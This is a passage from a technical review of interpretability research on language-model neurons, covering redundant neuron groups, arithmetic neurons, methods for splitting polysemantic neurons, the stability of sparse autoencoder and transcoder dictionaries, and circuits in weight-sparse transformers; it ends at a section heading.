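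Removing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, and removing the six did more damage. This may be because many of the other neurons promote words that suit the topic, whatever their first letter. Without the group, nothing in those layers would suppress "crucial".

This is strong evidence that a small mechanism can be spread over several addresses, but weaker evidence about what else each neuron does. The six neurons passed the tests as a group on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". This doesn't show that L14:11888 works only on such prompts, because the tests were of the whole group. If L14:11888 also worked with a different set of neurons on French text, the "an" group would probably not be sufficient on that text, so those prompts would not be among the 20,339.

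Even after "an", the group isn't always needed. Removing it changed little in common expressions such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example", presumably because other parts of the model can complete the phrase. So a neuron can be active in its usual context and still make little difference to the result.

### Why removing the strongest neuron changes so little

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. In every test, they kept the always-on neurons and set all the other neurons in the six layers to zero.

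| members of the group kept | mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| all except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 only | 0.68 |
| all except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

L14:11888 restores most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who only tested removing it would conclude that it has no part in the mechanism, even though keeping it alone might suggest that it is nearly the whole mechanism. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

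Neurons whose effects on the log-odds simply add up can produce this pattern, because probabilities level off near 100%. Suppose that without the six neurons, the next word has a 5% chance of beginning with a vowel, which corresponds to log-odds of about −3. The strongest neuron adds 5 to the log-odds, and each of the others adds 2. With all six, the log-odds are 12 and the probability is above 99.99%. Without the strongest, the log-odds are 7 and the probability is still 99.9%. With the strongest alone, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 88%. Each neuron adds the same amount to the log-odds whenever it is present, but its measured importance depends on which others are present.

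The numbers are invented, and real neurons may interact in other ways. The six neurons lie in successive layers, so an earlier one could change how strongly a later one responds. If the later neuron became more active when the earlier one was missing, that would also look like redundancy. The subset tests don't distinguish this from simple addition.

Other groups have little redundancy. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in a text. In one prompt about malware that disguises itself as Delta.exe, the intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing just one of the seven, L23:6134, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the intact model was certain of the name, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the model without the neuron gives that name a probability of less than 0.1%.

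The two results show only how replaceable each neuron is within one mechanism, so they don't establish that L23:6134 has one role and L14:11888 has several. A neuron that nothing can replace in copying names might also be important for something else.

### How much of the model do the groups cover?

Groups of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests on 10.3% of held-out prompts. A prompt counts toward this figure even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution, so most of these predictions are only partly explained. A single group accounted for the contributions of at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, and of at least twelve on 3.3%.

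Some groups will pass by luck, since the search tries thousands of groups and every combination of each group's layers. Shilov and colleagues estimated how often this happens by shuffling neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%. The real groups clearly do better than chance, but 3% is high enough that a group passing on a single prompt is weak evidence. Consistent effects over thousands of prompts, as with "an", are much stronger evidence.

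The smaller run also shows why the input role is not enough. When the researchers chose neurons by activation size, ignoring the gradient, the groups covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups did. Evidently, the prediction often doesn't depend on the neurons that are strongly active together.

A language model sorted one set of groups by function, labeling 42% as completing common phrases and 20% as adjusting the probability of a particular word. For example, two neurons in layer 29 make the word "fraction" less likely. The labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest that a mechanism found this way is often closer to a small correction than to a step of reasoning.

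The algorithm puts each neuron in only one group at any given setting, so the method cannot show how many mechanisms a neuron serves. One group performs addition and has neurons in layers 18 and 19, and another performs multiplication and has neurons in layers 18 to 21. If a neuron in layer 18 were essential to both, the algorithm would still assign it to only one of them. Pooling the six settings allows some overlap. The search also covers only each prompt's final token, so it misses mechanisms that pass information between positions.

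### Twenty-eight neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours

A more direct way to find out whether a neuron is reused is to compare the neurons involved in several tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama-3.1-8B for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, such as "What month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle at the position of the word "August" and could in principle answer by moving around that circle.

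They showed this by copying part of the running vector from one prompt to another. An optimization procedure found a small set of directions that carries the answer. When they copied the vector's values along these directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from the question about August into an addition prompt, it tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. The correct sum was often present even when the model's answer was wrong. For "Twenty months after October", for example, the model computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

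The addition happens largely in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons there whose output weights lie mostly or partly in the directions that carry the sum. By the same criterion, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of them are among the 28. They then removed the 28 neurons, or removed all the other neurons in the layer:

| task | accuracy of the intact model | without the 28 neurons | with only the 28 in layer 18 |
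|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The same few neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, therefore matter for all four tasks. Shilov and colleagues provide some independent support, because the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest attribution scores included 17 of the 28 on addition and 14 of the 15 on weekdays.

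Whether this is one mechanism or several depends on how finely we divide it. The 28 neurons fall into clusters whose activations rise and fall as the sum grows, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster works like a dial that goes round once per period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the dial with period 10 points to 72°, as it would for 2 or 12. The dial with period 20 separates 22 from 12 because it points to 36° for 22 and 216° for 12. The dial with period 100 would be enough to identify any sum below 100 alone, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. The dial with period 2 puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides, which helps the model avoid answering 21 or 23.

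The output directions of the clusters are perpendicular to each other, so each cluster can change its own output without affecting the others'. Clusters can also fail separately. Removing only neurons 10297 and 1712, which make up the cluster with period 2, shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

This seems best described as one addition mechanism with several parts, because the model combines all the dials into one sum and uses the result in all four tasks. A single neuron then carries out only one part of the mechanism. Neuron 8409, with period 10, responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, and it also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00. Its output helps set one dial whether the answer is a time or a month, so the neuron can serve four tasks while having one role.

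However, the neurons process their inputs somewhat differently across tasks. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use the gate mainly for one of the two numbers and w_up mainly for the other. In ordinary addition, both sets of weights respond to both numbers. The output is the same kind of sum in both cases, but a strict version of the one-mechanism claim, which requires a neuron to process its inputs the same way in every task, would fail even here.

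The two poles of these neurons also belong to the same mechanism. Reversing the sign of all 28 activations reduced the accuracy of addition to 3%, while removing them reduced it to 24%. This makes sense if many of the activations follow a wave that is positive for some sums and negative for others. The poles of such a neuron respond to different sums, but both control the same quantity.

All four tasks are forms of addition, so they can't show what neuron 8409 does in a recipe or a poem. Feucht and colleagues also didn't study subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July. The experiment shows that a neuron can keep its role across tasks that look different to us, but it doesn't rule out other roles for that neuron.

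### The neuron labelled "Lyndon B. Johnson"

A neuron can also have a role in arithmetic that its label doesn't mention. Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on a digit of the answer. One was L24/N8034, whose positive pole has a label about historical context, notably Lyndon B. Johnson. On these sums, it contributed mainly when the tens digit of the answer was 6. Its average attribution was 0.70% for sums with a 6 in the tens place and 0.02% for the rest. If we pick one sum from each group, the sum from the first group has the higher attribution in 88% of cases.

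A search of the labels for arithmetic neurons would not have found it. The labels come from texts that strongly activate each neuron, and those texts may well contain no sums.

Still, the two roles may be related. Johnson was president from 1963 to 1969, and Arora and colleagues describe the label as decade-related. The neuron might respond to a 6 in the tens place, whether in a year or a sum, and the label would then describe only one consequence of that feature. Or the neuron might have separate roles in history and arithmetic. The high attribution on sums is consistent with both explanations.

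The negative pole of L28/N10436 also has a label related to the sums it contributes to. The label describes years in texts about US presidents, with 2017 and 1797 as patterns, and the pole contributes almost only to sums that end in 7. By contrast, the label for the negative pole of L21/N10677 describes the word "and" before a list, which has no apparent link to the neuron's contribution to sums that end in 1.

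Arora and colleagues searched a great many neurons, so some matches could arise by chance. They repeated the search for remainders that should play no part in decimal addition, such as those after division by 3 or 7, and found no neuron that came close to matching. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the neurons tied to the last digit. The pattern for tens digits is noisier, and they suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead. Attribution also only estimates a neuron's effect. Removing L24/N8034 while the model computes 31 + 34 and 31 + 44 would test this effect more directly.

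### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

One way to decide whether L24/N8034 has one role or two would be to check whether the same earlier neurons activate it in both contexts. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method for image classifiers. It assumes that each feature of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit in the earlier layers, and that the neuron looks as if it mixes features because those circuits meet there.

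Suppose a neuron receives input from four neurons in the layer below, with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1. A photograph of a hairy dog gives those four neurons activations of 3, 2, 0 and 0, so they contribute 6, 4, 0 and 0. A picture of a maze gives them activations of 0, 0, 5 and 5, so they contribute 0, 0, 5 and 5. The neuron's input sum is 10 both times, but it comes from a different pair of neurons each time.

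PURE calculates such a list for each of the 100 images that most activate a neuron, by multiplying each earlier neuron's activation by the gradient. It then clusters the lists and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. It assigns a new image to the cluster nearest that image's list. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, this separated one neuron's images into lipsticks and boars. In the larger ResNet-101, PURE's groups of images were more coherent than those from clustering the activations of the whole layer. One reason is that the whole layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. If a neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, a boat or an aeroplane elsewhere in the photograph changes the layer's activations but hardly affects what drives that neuron.

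PURE assumes that each feature has its own circuit, which can be wrong in two ways. One feature might be computed by several circuits. In InceptionV1, for example, earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, so PURE could split a dog-head neuron in two. Two unrelated features might also reach a neuron through the same polysemantic neurons in the layer below, and PURE would then fail to separate them. Because the researcher chooses the number of clusters, PURE can also split a neuron with one meaning, such as a ResNet-50 neuron that responds fairly consistently to coral structure.

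PURE doesn't change the network, so you can't use it to switch off the boar half of a neuron and keep the lipstick half. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) later turned the clusters into real units by replacing one channel with three. The first two channels each handle one concept and lack the connections that matter only for the other. Both keep the connections that the concepts share, so the third channel subtracts what they count twice. The network's output stays exactly the same, but the method only works if you know in advance which two image classes the channel serves.

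*DUNE* removes this requirement by finding the clusters without class labels or a preset number of clusters. It then divides the neuron's input weights among the subunits. In the example with the dog and the maze, one subunit would have weights of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the other 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a fifth input with a weight of 3 mattered equally to both, each subunit would give it a weight of 1.5. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so together the subunits reproduce the neuron's input sum exactly.

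On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, this raised a score for the coherence of each unit's top images from 36 to 65 while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The subunits also allowed more precise interventions. In a model that writes image captions, the researchers suppressed subunits linked to an object, such as a cake. This preserved more of the rest of the caption than suppressing whole neurons did when both methods removed the object equally well.

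That is good evidence that the division is useful, but a subunit isn't necessarily a mechanism. Subunits can have negative values, so a dog subunit at 5 and a maze subunit at −5 can cancel, leaving the neuron's input sum at zero. The subunits also all feed into the original neuron, which has a single set of output weights. Later layers receive only the total from this neuron, which doesn't show whether a dog or a maze produced it.

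Such methods therefore divide only a neuron's input role, not its output role. The modes that Tigges and colleagues identify reflect both. If we applied PURE to L24/N8034, we might find that one set of earlier neurons drives it in texts about Johnson and another set drives it in sums. But if later layers used the activation in both cases to make a 6 more likely in the tens place, the neuron would have two input roles but one output role.

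## Do other units keep one meaning better than neurons?

PURE and *DUNE* divide up existing neurons. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead use newly trained units, each with its own input and output weights. Many researchers have preferred these units, called dictionary entries, to neurons because they seemed more likely to have one meaning each.

### How a dictionary replaces neurons

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, a vector x with one number per neuron, and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder first computes a strength for every entry i:

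f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

A decoder then adds up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here e_i is the entry's list of encoder weights, d_i is its direction (a vector of length 1), and b and c_i are constants. Each entry is therefore a ReLU neuron in a small added network. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

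In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the encoder and decoder could both use the directions A, B and C. The dictionary would then have one entry for each feature, although the layer has only two neurons. It would exactly reconstruct any feature that appears alone.

However, the objective rewards having few active entries, whether or not they are meaningful. Suppose a layer represents trees as (1, 0) and pavements as (0, 1), and an input contains both, each with a strength of 3. Separate entries for trees and pavements have a total strength of 6, while a single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same input with a strength of 4.24. If trees and pavements nearly always appear together, the dictionary may learn one entry for "tree beside a pavement" and no separate entry for either.

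A transcoder has the same two parts, but its encoder takes the MLP's input and its decoder predicts the MLP's output, so it replaces the whole layer. Many newer dictionaries replace the penalty on total strength. TopK dictionaries keep only the k strongest entries for each token, and JumpReLU dictionaries set each entry to zero unless it exceeds its own learned threshold.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 entries

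Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers focused on one with 4,096. On the 14-point scale where the median neuron scored 0, the median sample of an entry's activations scored 12.

Each entry also has an address, such as "A/1/3450" for entry 3,450 from training run 1 on model A. This label is more complete than "L14:11888" because it identifies the trained weights, but it is no better evidence that the entry has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues had to test that separately.

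*Towards Monosemanticity* reports that the dictionary entry A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the entry. That share rises from 25% when the entry is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would therefore overestimate how specific the entry is, just as with a neuron.

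Entry A/1/3450 responds to some text that isn't Arabic, and it also misses some Arabic. In five random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another entry for Arabic script, A/1/3134, was active there.

It is still a much better unit for Arabic than any neuron in this model. Its direction has coefficients of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations follow it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone examining the neurons one at a time would have missed it.

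A dictionary also captures only part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096 entries, the model lost 21% of the MLP's benefit to its predictions. With 131,072 entries the loss was 5.5%, so a larger dictionary captures more but leaves many more entries to interpret.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Entries can be reordered in the same way as neurons, so retraining a dictionary gives them new indices. An entry may still have a counterpart in another dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from another seed and a dictionary for it. Entry 1,334 in that dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic entry in the first. But they had picked the Arabic entry partly because it was easy to study.

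A broader test came from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. An algorithm then paired every entry in one dictionary with a different entry in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. It did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if both searches gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

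Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their entries for an MLP in Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 entries each, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Training more dictionaries was slow to produce matches for the remaining entries. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the other eight. Older dictionaries, trained with the penalty on total strength, agreed more than TopK ones.

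Many of the unshared entries are easy to interpret, which suggests they aren't just noise. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters or small groups of them inside longer words. Shared entries had better descriptions on average, but an entry can evidently have a good description without appearing in both dictionaries.

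Two dictionaries can also have different entries but jointly represent the same thing. For example, one might cover a plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and the other with directions at 45° and 135°. Both pairs span the same plane, although no entry in the first has a cosine above 0.71 with one in the second. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found something like this. Unstable entries carried little information about the model's activations or predictions, and they clustered in small subspaces that did recur across seeds. The instability therefore matters less for reconstructing a layer, but an individual entry's meaning still partly depends on the seed.

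Good reconstruction is also poor evidence that a dictionary's entries are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstructions from the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its entries had a strict match in the reference dictionary. That share rose to 29% with 50 million training tokens.

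Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that a small dictionary learns the most common ones while a larger one adds rarer ones. They argue that a combined entry, as in the example with trees and pavements, becomes a disadvantage once the inputs vary enough, because the dictionary then needs a way to describe a tree without a pavement. Under certain assumptions, including that the number of active entries is set appropriately, they prove that even a dictionary that is too small will approximately recover common atomic features.

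Their experiments give the theory some support. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,000 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so dictionaries for an MLP layer may behave differently.

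The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest, because a growing dictionary can gain stable entries while gaining unstable ones even faster. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the number of entries shared within a pair rose from 9,800 to 22,000 as the dictionaries grew from about 32,000 entries to a million, but their share of the dictionary fell from 30% to 2%. A randomly chosen entry from a very large dictionary is therefore unlikely to be stable, even if the dictionary contains more stable entries than a small one.

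### Neurons do better in circuits than expected

Dictionaries were also supposed to give smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

Earlier work had used the MLP's output, the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, as the "neuron" baseline. The coordinates of that vector have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before multiplication by the output weights, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

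They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting input to its actual value, and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten backward passes in their set-up, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models. Their replacement, RelP, takes one backward pass and treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, so that credit passes through the network as if it were linear.

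For example, silu(g) is g multiplied by a factor that depends on g. The function reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at g = −1.28, where its gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by g would give the gate no credit. RelP holds the factor fixed at 0.22, so the credit is 0.22 × −1.28 ≈ −0.28, which matches the function's output. When a gated neuron multiplies silu(g) by u, RelP gives half the credit to each.

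Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which "have" should follow rather than "has". They selected the neurons on one set of sentences and evaluated them on another, replacing all other neurons' activations with averages. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

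faithfulness = (circuit − everything averaged) / (whole model − everything averaged)

Suppose the preference for "have" is 5 units in the whole model, 1 with everything averaged, and 4.6 in the circuit. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 90%. A reverse test averaged only the circuit's neurons, which should destroy the preference.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and circuits of sparse autoencoder entries were no smaller for the same performance. Neurons also have the advantage of not needing "error" units. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer imperfectly, so its circuits can include these units to stand for whatever it missed, and they have no interpretation.

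But a small circuit can be made of neurons that are hard to interpret. For the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups an earlier team had found with transcoders in another model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected, but changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. The six groups are good evidence that some neurons have recognizable roles, but they cover less than a tenth of the circuit, and a researcher chose them for being recognizable.

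### Entries that copy neurons

Neurons and dictionaries perform similarly, perhaps partly because many dictionary entries are neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that circuits built from transcoder entries and circuits built from neurons often contained units with nearly the same weights and the same effects. They call such an entry a neuron feature.

To count as a neuron feature, an entry must resemble a single pole of a neuron in both its encoder and its decoder. The encoder must have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with w_up + w_gate or w_up − w_gate, and the decoder must meet the same threshold with the neuron's output direction. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such matches, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, even the best of 20,480 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1 with a given entry. In most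 of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a visible cluster, separate from the other entries.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active unusually often. In 13 publicly available transcoders, measured two-thirds of the way through each model with a threshold of 0.6, they accounted for 38% to 83% of all activations. Among the Gemma 3 models, this share rose from 58% in the smallest to 83% in the largest. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59%.

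These entries differ somewhat from their neurons. A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 45°, and in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B a neuron feature was typically active only a third as often as its neuron. An entry could therefore be a cleaner version of the neuron, active for the neuron's main meaning and inactive for much of the rest. That would help explain why transcoder entries did better than neurons across the wider range in the sorting test.

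The entries that copy neurons are also the most stable. In the smallest of the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with two seeds, 94% of these neuron features reappeared under the other seed, and they made up 78% of all the entries that reappeared. This makes sense, because changing the seed changes only where the dictionary's training starts, and the neurons stay the same.

However, this result depends heavily on how one trains the transcoder:

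| transcoder with about 262,000 entries | neuron features | entries that reappear with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main training code | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second training code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second training code | 13,000 | 67,000 |

With JumpReLU, at most about a fifth of the stable entries can be copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the rest. Their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer therefore seems too strong, at least when reliability is judged by stability.

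Some of the instability in TopK transcoders may come from incomplete learning. The encoders of neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, while those of the other entries had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. An entry that has barely moved from its random start will differ between seeds. When the encoders started at neuron directions instead, 92% of them ended up with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and training reached the same loss. Very different dictionaries can therefore describe the same layer about equally well, so we can't use a low loss to decide which description is right.

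### Which units are faithful to the layer?

A transcoder can predict a layer's output well and still respond differently from the layer when its input changes. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table that lists, for one input, how much a small change in each input coordinate would change each output coordinate. They measured similarity as a cosine, where 1 means the two Jacobians are identical except for scale.

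In Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other entries together scored only about 0.05. In late layers, a similar number of the layer's own neurons matched or exceeded the full transcoder. That comparison favors the neurons because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. The comparison between the two kinds of transcoder entry doesn't have this bias, so it is more informative.

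They also replaced all the MLPs in whole models, either with transcoders or with only the strongest neurons in each layer. Without correction, the strongest neurons did badly. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was larger than that of always predicting the average output. After they trained a linear correction to each layer's output, the models with neurons stayed closer to the original's predictions, by KL divergence, than the models with transcoders did, but the transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs better.

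Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. They may be right, but the correction was trained partly to reduce the divergence used in the comparison, and the transcoders received no such correction.

Transcoders and neurons lead to the same mechanism for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for entries that write to the directions carrying the sum. Most were neuron features of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified in layer 18, and only the neuron features had strong effects. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

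### Early layers and two-word phrases

Neurons are a weaker basis in the early layers. In the first half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for 22% of the transcoders' activations, compared with 53% in the second half. In circuits, neuron features make up at most a third of the early-layer entries, and a smaller share of the most influential ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

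The difference is clearest for two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the single unit from the first six layers that best separated texts with the phrase from texts with only one of its words. They then checked whether the excerpt that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the units came from a publicly available transcoder of Gemma 3 4B, and for 0.0% when they were the model's neurons.

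The neurons still carry information about the phrases. A simple classifier could detect the phrases from neurons with a score of 0.988, where guessing gives 0.5. But no single neuron seems to be devoted to one phrase. For example, a neuron might respond to "security" in many phrases, and the network could distinguish "social security" by combining that neuron with others. Such sharing is likely because each layer has 20,480 poles and the researchers found 11,614 phrases common enough to consider, so giving every phrase its own pole would leave little room for anything else. The transcoder has more room, with about 262,000 entries per layer.

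Not all transcoders have this advantage. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, but only 2.6% with an ordinary TopK transcoder. Neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B reached 20.1%. So having many units helps, but the training method matters at least as much. The test covered only early layers, where neurons do worst.

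Transcoders can also separate meanings later in a network. The Russian word for "red" activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder has entries specific to red, each of which combines two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that dictionaries can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure whether the model itself uses such entries as units.

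### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network whose neurons each have one meaning, instead of adding a dictionary afterwards. They allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time, but found that the neurons were still polysemantic, even with a single active neuron per token.

They explain why with a network that has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though no two features are ever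 active at once.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

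They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task when all other units were fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

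The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons. Neuron 985 is positive on any opening quotation mark, and neuron 460 is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses neuron 985 to find the mark and copies the value of neuron 460 to the end of the string. Neuron 460's positive and negative values have opposite meanings, but they form one feature in the sense that both indicate the type of mark.

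Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some neurons also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

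### When pruning changes what a unit does

A 2026 replication using models trained on simple stories also found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But it raised doubts about whether such circuits show what the full model does. The search looks for any set of units that performs the task once everything else is switched off, and a large network contains many possible sets.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that chose the right word more than 95% of the time. It is reassuring that the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 units, but the search could evidently also assemble a mechanism for a task that the model had no reason to learn.

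Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. If the two people always have opposite genders, a model can get the pronoun right either by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. The full model was also right about 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on reversing the second person's gender. Yet many of the circuits found from opposite-gender examples failed almost completely on same-gender ones.

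Individual units changed too. One had negative activations on women's names in the pruned circuit but positive activations on men's names in the full model. Its address and weights were the same in both, but pruning had switched off many of the units that fed into it. Someone who labeled the unit by its behavior in the circuit would have given it the wrong label for the full model.

The replication set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages, which tends to give larger circuits and may give more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that at least one of their circuits reflects the full model. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted from this that the full model would miss a closing bracket in very long lists and add one too many if a comment before the list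 contained unmatched brackets. The full model made both mistakes. The circuits in the replication failed this kind of test.

Arora and colleagues chose their neurons by attribution score rather than by searching for the set that gave the best result, so their circuits should be less prone to this problem. But they also evaluated the circuits by replacing almost everything else with averages, so similar checks on new kinds of sentence would be useful.

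Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time over varied text. They set the weight to zero, find where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule describing those places. They then test the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must repair at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must repair no more than a quarter.

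By this test, 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in a sparse story model had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. In the code model from Gao and colleagues, the figure was 15%. Sparse training therefore seems to make a network's parts easier to describe, independently of any pruned circuit, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these sparse models had no short description that held up on new text.

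## How can one test whether a neuron is a single unit?

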